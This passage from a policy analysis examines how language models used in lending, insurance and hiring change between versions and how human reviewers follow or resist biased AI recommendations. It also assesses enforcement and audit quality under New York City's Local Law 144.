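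Guo is a single author writing about peer review, and a loan file gives a model less room for opinion than a research paper does. Large changes also aren't inevitable, since OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29% of the papers in every generation. But the problem also arises in essay marking. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions and could not show that any pair marked equivalently. One update to Claude Sonnet improved the measure of agreement and the next reduced it, so the effect of one update is a poor guide to the effect of the next.

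Providers may also update a model without notice. A lender's software usually reaches a rented model through an API, a connection that identifies the model by name, and some providers can change the model behind that name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and co-authors tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

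The same paper cites an early comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As a baseline, they also measured how often one version's answers differed between repeated runs, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A lender that reruns its trial applications only after an announced change will miss an unannounced one, so it should also rerun them on a fixed schedule. A contract that fixes the model version would help until the provider retires that version.

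### Which gaps testing could close

Some of these gaps in understanding persist mainly because few firms run the necessary tests on their own systems, but others would remain even if a lender had an unlimited testing budget.

| Gap | What a deployer can find out by testing | What needs new science |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers on identical runs | How often results change near the threshold, and how many runs to average | Why one file is unstable and a similar one is not |
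| Sensitivity to wording and format | How the formats and prompts it is considering perform on its own files | How to predict the effect of wording that nobody has tried |
| Unreliable confidence | Whether high confidence goes with fewer errors on facts it can check | How to train models whose confidence stays reliable on unfamiliar cases |
| Stated reasons that omit the cause | Whether each stated reason affects the result | Whether the list of reasons is complete |
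| Hidden information about race or gender | Whether the current system treats matched applications differently | Where the model holds the information, and whether a future change could bring it into use |
| Changes between versions | How the new version decides old files | How to predict the change, or explain it, from the way the provider trained the model |

Inconsistency between runs is the easiest problem to reduce. A lender can run each file several times, average the scores and refer applicants close to the threshold to a loan officer. It can also manage model updates if it is able to test a new version on old files before switching, though it will still learn what each update changed only by measuring it.

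Stated reasons are the hardest to check. If a letter gives three reasons, an auditor can test all three with a few dozen runs. To establish that there was no fourth, the auditor would have to try every detail in the file and every combination of details, or trace the decision through the model's internal calculations. A file with three months of bank statements has too many combinations to try in practice, and nobody can yet reliably trace a large model's decisions. More testing would make an omission less likely, but the lender still couldn't guarantee that its letter listed everything that counted against the electrician.

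## Experiments on human review of model decisions

A lender that doubts its model's consistency or stated reasons can have a person check the decisions. How well this protects customers depends on which decisions the reviewer sees and how many of the wrong ones the reviewer notices.

### Four forms of review

Suppose an insurer's model decides 10,000 claims and gets 5% of them wrong, refusing 400 valid claims and paying 100 invalid ones. The insurer could arrange human review in four ways.

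One form of human review is case-by-case approval, in which a person confirms or overrules every recommendation before it takes effect. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for matching oversight to risk, applies this to bank loans. In its example, a loan officer has the final say, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and can suspend the system if it proves biased. Such approval could in principle stop any error in time, but it is expensive, and a busy officer can easily confirm recommendations without reading the files. Courts have already considered token reviews in disputes over Uber drivers and over insurance claims refused within seconds.

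In sample review, a person checks a random selection of decisions after they are made. This can show how often the model errs, but it corrects very few of the errors.

Escalation sends only doubtful cases to a person. This saves time but misses errors the model makes confidently, and an overconfident model such as GPT-5.6 Sol can make many of these. A related design withholds the model's advice when the model is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a study with clinicians in which this design did more good than harm overall but increased false negatives, cases in which a clinician misses a real problem.

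In review on appeal, a person re-examines the model's decision only if the customer objects. The customer can supply facts missing from the file, which no other form of review reliably does. But nobody appeals when the insurer wrongly pays a claim, and many people with a valid complaint never appeal.

To compare the four, suppose that reviewers notice half the errors in the files they read, that the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence contain 300 of the errors, and that one in ten wrongly refused customers appeals.

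| Form of review | Errors in the files reviewed | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of all 10,000 decisions | 500 | 250 |
| Random sample of 200 | 10 | 5 |
| Escalation of the 1,000 least certain | 300 | 150 |
| Appeals | 40 | 20 |

### What a sample can measure

The reviewer of the 2% sample finds five errors in 200 files and reports an error rate of 2.5%, half the true rate. A larger sample would not correct this estimate, but it would make the insurer more confident in it. A reviewer who read all 10,000 files would find 250 errors and again report 2.5%. With 200 files, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.7% and happens to include the true rate. With 2,000 files and 50 errors found, it would run from about 1.9% to 3.3% and exclude the true rate.

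Reviewers can also object to decisions that were right. If p is the true error rate, d the share of errors the reviewer notices, and f the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly marks as errors, the reported rate will on average be

p·d + (1 − p)·f,

and the insurer can recover the true rate from

p = (reported rate − f) / (d − f).

To estimate d and f, the insurer can mix in files whose right answers it already knows. If the reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted errors and raises no false alarms, the corrected estimate is 0.025 / 0.5 = 5%. With only 40 planted errors, however, the detection rate could be anywhere from 34% to 66%, and because of that uncertainty alone, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3.8% to 7.4%.

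### Automation bias and its opposite

Reviewers who see a machine's recommendation may not judge the file independently. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should not. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a loan officer confirms a model's mistaken refusal. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a loan officer overlooks a forged bank statement.

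The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that they believed an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. A lender creates the same problem if it requires a written explanation for overruling the model but not for agreeing with it.

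People can also distrust a machine too much and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measured the combined result of both tendencies by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

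The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

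Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference to task performance on average. However, the results varied widely between experiments, most of which predate current language models. A lender may also have reasons other than task performance to involve a person, such as having someone who can answer for the decision.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model while they worked through written cases. Access did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

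### How biased advice changed hiring choices

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a racially biased recommendation. They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three men to interview.

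Four of the five résumés were about equally good, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Two of the good résumés had names and memberships that suggested a white candidate, and the other two suggested a black, Asian or Hispanic one. Anyone who chose three of the four good candidates had to pick more from one group than the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates were in the majority.

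The recommendations were simulated. In the moderate conditions, they either copied or reversed the racial preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking résumés. In the severe conditions, they recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table compares how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates for high-paid and low-paid jobs.

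| Recommendation | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours white | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favours non-white | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely favours white | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
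| Severely favours non-white | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias in the AI's recommendations almost exactly and resisted a severe one only slightly. When the AI severely favoured non-white candidates for high-paid jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor chose white candidates about 45 percentage points less often. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Wilson and colleagues report that these participants selected candidates who defied the stereotype 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for bias training.

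The candidates were equally qualified, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment therefore shows that human reviewers can fail to correct a bias in the recommendations, but not that they would follow a recommendation against a clearly better candidate. The researchers also dropped the 345 of the original 2,300 trials (15%) in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate, so the results omit some careless decisions that a lender couldn't ignore.

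### Bankers who knew that the system might discriminate

In the experiment closest to lending, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The AI was a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, so the results apply only partly to language models.

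The researchers first gave members of the public a loan worth €4.30. The money tripled, and each borrower decided how much to repay. The bankers later saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to, knowing that their pay depended on the repayment. The human resources staff made similar choices about who would do best at adding up numbers. A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans.

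The researchers warned the group using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it no less than the other group followed the fair system. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic system. The generic system also shifted choices against Italian applicants.

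However, when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the system, and on average those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion. The professionals relied on the system much less than participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment did, perhaps because these applicants visibly differed in age, income and education, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing. Even this weak reliance reversed the direction of the gender bias.

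In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they needed clearer guidance on when to overrule the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A loan officer with similar views might notice a discriminatory pattern and still confirm the system's refusals.

### Caseworkers and doctors who use language models

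Caseworkers who advise people on welfare benefits, like loan officers, apply complicated rules to individual circumstances. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult questions about benefits such as food stamps and used them to test how a chatbot's accuracy affects that of caseworkers in Los Angeles. The trial involved 125 caseworkers, according to Nava, which built the chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. The questions that matter for oversight are those the chatbot gets wrong, and an average gain can conceal losses on them.

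*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that looked directly at such losses among 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% and the rest scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since this averages over all six cases, the loss on the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large. The training clearly didn't stop the errors from misleading doctors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

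Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and co-authors in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, so the radiologists had grounds to trust the system. A lender's officers may come to trust a model in a similar way if it performs well in its first month.

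In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and much of that gain disappeared when the suggestions were biased. The staff who benefit most from a model may therefore be the least able to catch its mistakes.

No comparable experiment seems to exist for claims handlers, or for loan officers who review a language model's output.

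### Green's objection to relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 relied on human discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

According to Green, most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors. Green concludes that a policy allowing an algorithm only if a person oversees it makes a faulty algorithm acceptable without making it safer, and shifts blame from those who chose the system to the employee who uses it.

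One of Green's examples is a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the court has no reason to allow a score that may never change a sentence, and if the score may change one, the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the doubts about its accuracy.

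Detroit police arrested a man because facial recognition software had misidentified him. Their chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. A lender could similarly blame an officer for confirming a mistaken refusal, even though the lender had bought the model and given the officer 50 files an hour to review.

Green wrote about governments but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. Defenders of human review could reply that it fails mainly when organizations do it badly, and can point to several improvements.

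**Training.** Green accepts that training reduces automation bias but cites evidence that it doesn't eliminate it. The trial in Pakistan is consistent with this.

Giving reviewers more time helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists did not abandon correct judgements for wrong AI advice more often when under time pressure, though the pressure appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

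Reviewers need the authority to overrule a model, but they may use it badly. Green cites evidence that US judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same score. But he acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their algorithm's errors.

A firm can withhold the model's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and Green considers it promising, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The researchers calculate an automation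 bias rate of about 7% (38 / 560), but the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. Withholding the recommendation also uses up most of the time that the model was supposed to save, so a lender could do it only for applicants near the approval threshold.

Measured override rates can reveal an officer who never disagrees with the model, but they are a weak measure of review quality. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 recommendations wrong. One officer overrules exactly those 50 and leaves no errors. Another overrules 50 at random, which would on average fix 2.5 errors and create 47.5 new ones, leaving 95. Both officers have an override rate of 5%, so an auditor has to check samples of both the overrides and the agreements against the files.

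These replies weaken Green's first step more than his second. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people can improve on a machine when they are better at the task, so review is worth having where the officer has information that the model lacks. But none of the improvements works well enough for a firm to assume that its own reviewers catch errors. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that oversight works, publish it and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. A private lender has no electorate to give that approval, but it could test its officers with planted errors and give the results to its auditor or supervisor.

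### From hired participants to staff with caseloads

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two at most, and the participants had little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that these conditions affect the results. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had hired online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias had experts do tasks that resembled their own work, and the few such studies that did find automation bias found much weaker evidence of it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds of following wrong advice from an AI on easy identification tasks were about 60% lower among participants from the US Military Academy than among the general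 public.

Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how often a professional would follow bad advice, but they could also understate it. Dratsch and co-authors' system was wrong in 12 of its last 40 suggestions, and the doctors in Pakistan met errors in half of their cases. An officer whose model errs once in 20 files, and who has 60 more to finish before going home, has less reason to stay alert. Few laboratory participants have a manager who counts completed files or learn months later that a borrower they approved has defaulted. Habits can also change in ways that a single session cannot show. Use of the Los Angeles chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

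A lender can test how much its officers rely on the model by hiding the model's recommendation on a random tenth of files. Suppose that, among applicants the model would refuse, officers approve 30% when they can't see the recommendation and 5% when they can. The recommendation would then be changing the outcome for a quarter of these applicants, though not necessarily for the worse.

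## New York City's mandatory bias audits in practice

New York City has required employers to audit some of their hiring tools since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. Gaebler and colleagues described the law in 2024 as the most developed audit mandate. It doesn't apply to decisions about customers, but several teams have studied it closely, so it is a good source of evidence on what firms do when a government orders audits and leaves the firms to arrange them.

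### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, considers that test met only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

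Suppose two employers rent the same résumé-scoring tool. One bases its decisions 40% on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a written test, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one, because it gives the score 30% of the weight and the interview and test 35% each.

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results on its website. The summary gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must also tell candidates beforehand that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree.

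Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool without violating the law, though other discrimination laws still apply. The law's supporters expected that publishing the results would lead candidates to avoid employers with bad ones, and employers to demand fairer tools from vendors.

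### Why a missing audit proves little

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

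According to Wright and colleagues, nobody can tell whether the employers for which a search found nothing, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. They call this problem "null compliance" and list seven reasons why a search might find nothing, only some of which involve a violation.

| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
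| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses a covered tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not by doing so, but it must still publish the audit |
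| It posted the documents where the students couldn't find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be easy to find |

Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Outsiders can't check such answers, because whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives it internally.

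The definition became this narrow partly through lobbying. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits and read 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers exempt themselves. The test stayed in the rules, as industry groups wanted. The law firm Fisher Phillips confirms that an employer can properly claim exemption as long as human managers play the predominant role in its decisions.

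This exemption looks unwise given Wilson and colleagues' experiment, in which participants made the final choice but still reproduced the AI's moderate bias. An employer whose staff did the same could truthfully report that people make its decisions, and no one would have to audit the tool that influenced those decisions.

### Which results employers publish

Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. No federal rule protects employers that publish voluntarily or under a local law. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using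 the tool.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, but auditors said in the interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8. Selective publication would explain the difference, but the evidence for it is the auditors' testimony, since the unpublished audits are not available for comparison.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Much of the difference between that figure and 9 in 386 comes from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit can have up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of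 audits with all 23 would contain at least one.

Even a motivated applicant would struggle to use these reports. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. None of the reports they found explained enough to help a candidate decide whether to apply. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and noticed that some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, erasing the earlier results.

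### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the DCWP's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's office called the enforcement "ineffective".

The DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which performs these audits. The DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had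 offered relevant expertise.

The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several, so the gap between 1 and 17 doesn't show how many employers break the law. Because the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the review also could not find employers that had ignored the law completely.

The DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and the complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as members of the public with complaints about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about automated hiring tools. Applicants also often don't know when AI is screening them, according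 to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so many would have had no reason to call.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. These refusals weaken its defence, because the department loses three in four complaints and so can't treat a shortage of them as a sign that employers are obeying the law.

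Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state Comptroller's office concluded that the department could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. As of mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

The DCWP has since become more active. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among his priorities, but the early initiatives WilmerHale describes mostly concern pricing, subscriptions and customer service. The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. It is unclear whether any employer has paid a fine under Local Law 144. In *A Local Law To conduct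 a study and publish a report* (2026), the New York City Council ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### What the published figures leave out

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits had more applicants with missing information than with complete information. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the range of selection rates that a group might really have had. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

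s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose an employer's tool selected 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 180 of 400 in group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their group. If all 100 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's rate would be 180 / 500 = 36% and the ratio would be 0.72. If the tool selected all 100 instead, the ratio would be 1.12.

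On this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the missing applicants were distributed across groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some employers guess at missing demographic data. The rules forbid audits based on inferred race or sex, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that such inference continues, often from applicants' names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were men.

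The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a retailer selects 50% of 4,500 applicants in each of two groups, and a bank selects 50% of 500 applicants in group A and 30% of 500 in group B. The bank's own ratio is 0.60, but the pooled ratio is 0.96, and the bank is allowed to publish the pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues found matching results in reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and thought they likely came from the same analyses. This can be legal, but readers usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

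An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule is meant to avoid ratios based on a handful of people. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, auditors used it to leave out 20% of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups. A percentage threshold serves the rule's purpose poorly because it can also exclude large groups. At an employer with 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is enough people to estimate the group's selection rate to within about two percentage points.

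An auditor may use test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports were based on test data. In one case, the scores came from a random number generator, so the results contained no information about the tool. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 applicants, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them come from group A and 30 from group B, the selection rates are 14% and 6%, a ratio of 0.43.

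Auditors don't calculate the impact ratio consistently. By definition it can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a higher value because the auditors had chosen different comparison groups, for example after excluding a small group with a high selection rate.

The law doesn't require anyone to check whether a tool identifies better candidates, or whether it discriminates by age, disability or pregnancy. The first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants, and the audit New York requires would not have detected such bias.

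### Weaknesses that grow with a language model

Most of the published reports describe older kinds of hiring software. Several of their weaknesses would become more serious if the tool were a language model.

Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, partly because the reports lacked version numbers. Some 2024 audits also appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 audits. These problems would not be tolerable in audits of a language model, whose verdicts can change drastically from one version to the next, as Guo found with Claude Opus, though they might be for a scoring formula that changes slowly.

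Pooling data across employers is also harder to justify when the tool is a language model. Employers that rent a conventional scoring tool share a formula, but those that rent a language model may each write their own prompt and add their own company description. Karvonen and Marks found that such details could create gaps of several points, so a pooled ratio might describe a system that none of the employers uses.

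The missing check on age and disability also matters more for language models. A conventional tool can often leave out the fields that record them, but a language model reads the whole application, so its decision may be influenced by a graduation date from 1979 or a year's absence for medical treatment. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2 disfavoured people over 60.

A language model could also fall outside the law entirely. If it writes a summary of each candidate for a recruiter and gives no score, label or ranking, the summary arguably isn't the kind of simplified output that the rules describe, even though it can easily influence who gets an interview.

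Language models make missing demographic data easier to work around, but the problem of small groups stays much the same. An auditor can run paired tests on altered copies of real applications without knowing any applicant's race. The law would classify these copies as test data, the same category as the random numbers, so it needs a stricter definition of test data. These tests would supplement the impact ratios rather than replace them.

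### Who counts as an independent auditor

Local Law 144 defines an independent auditor mainly as someone with no financial stake in the employer or the tool. It doesn't require the auditor to have a licence or qualification. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

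Groves and colleagues found people doing four different jobs that were all called auditing. Some prepared clients for an audit, some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, some advised on how to reduce bias, and some certified that another auditor had done the work properly. Many had existing relationships with their clients. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that a separate department was independent enough.

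Much of the dispute is about how auditors are paid. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and two interviewees found that advising companies and preparing them for audits was more lucrative than helping them conduct the audits. An auditor who hopes to sell a client these services has a reason not to upset the client. Two other interviewees pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars US financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

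Other interviewees thought a strict separation would make audits worse. One said working closely with clients to improve their records was the only way to get data good enough to audit. That is a reasonable argument for having someone help the client, but that person doesn't also have to sign the report. For this reason, two interviewees who mainly prepared clients for audits refused to call themselves auditors.

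Even independent auditors need data to do their work. Employers usually rent their tools, and the law places no duties on the vendors, so auditors had to negotiate for records, sometimes despite confidentiality agreements. One auditor said the DCWP gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution monitoring in which both independent auditors and the firms they inspected reported false data, but they could not check whether this happens in New York.

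Only eleven auditors produced the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, accounted for 56%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Because auditors share no common standard, clients can shop for a favourable opinion. Gerchick and colleagues mention licensing or accreditation as possible safeguards, but accreditation would work only with agreed standards to test auditors against, which Lam and colleagues found lacking.

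The required calculations are also simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company, Eticas, built to do this. Automation could prevent arithmetic errors and lower the price of an audit, but it would not help with missing records or an employer's claim to be exempt.

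### From job applicants to customers

The low number of published audits reflects the design of Local Law 144 more than the value of auditing. Employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and they faced a legal risk if they published bad results but almost none if they published nothing. A law on lending or insurance with the same features would probably have similar results. The New York evidence also can't show whether the audits reduced discrimination, because researchers don't know how many employers use covered tools or what the unpublished results were.

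The definition of a covered tool would be an even bigger problem for customer decisions. Financial firms mostly say that their AI makes recommendations and people decide, so a rule like New York's could exempt most of them. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that reduces a job seeker's data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. An equivalent rule for credit would cover the electrician's lender because its model gives her a score, even though a loan officer can overrule it.

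Lawmakers should not copy the ban on inferred race without considering that it would prevent many lenders from publishing the ratios. Employers can ask applicants about their race for statistical purposes, but these lenders have to estimate it. An auditor could publish such estimates with their likely error, and add paired tests.

Publishing audits also helps customers less than job seekers, who can at least read an audit before applying. Someone whose insurance claim is refused chose the insurer long before, and a person whose bank account is closed may not have known that a model was involved. Colorado's law against algorithmic bias in insurance has been in force since November 2023, but Groves and colleagues note that it doesn't require independent audits.

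Bank examiners can ask to see records without waiting for a complaint, which is an advantage over the oversight of New York's employers. Retailers that use a model to refuse refunds face no comparable routine examination. Self-reporting is a weak substitute, even inside government. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use.

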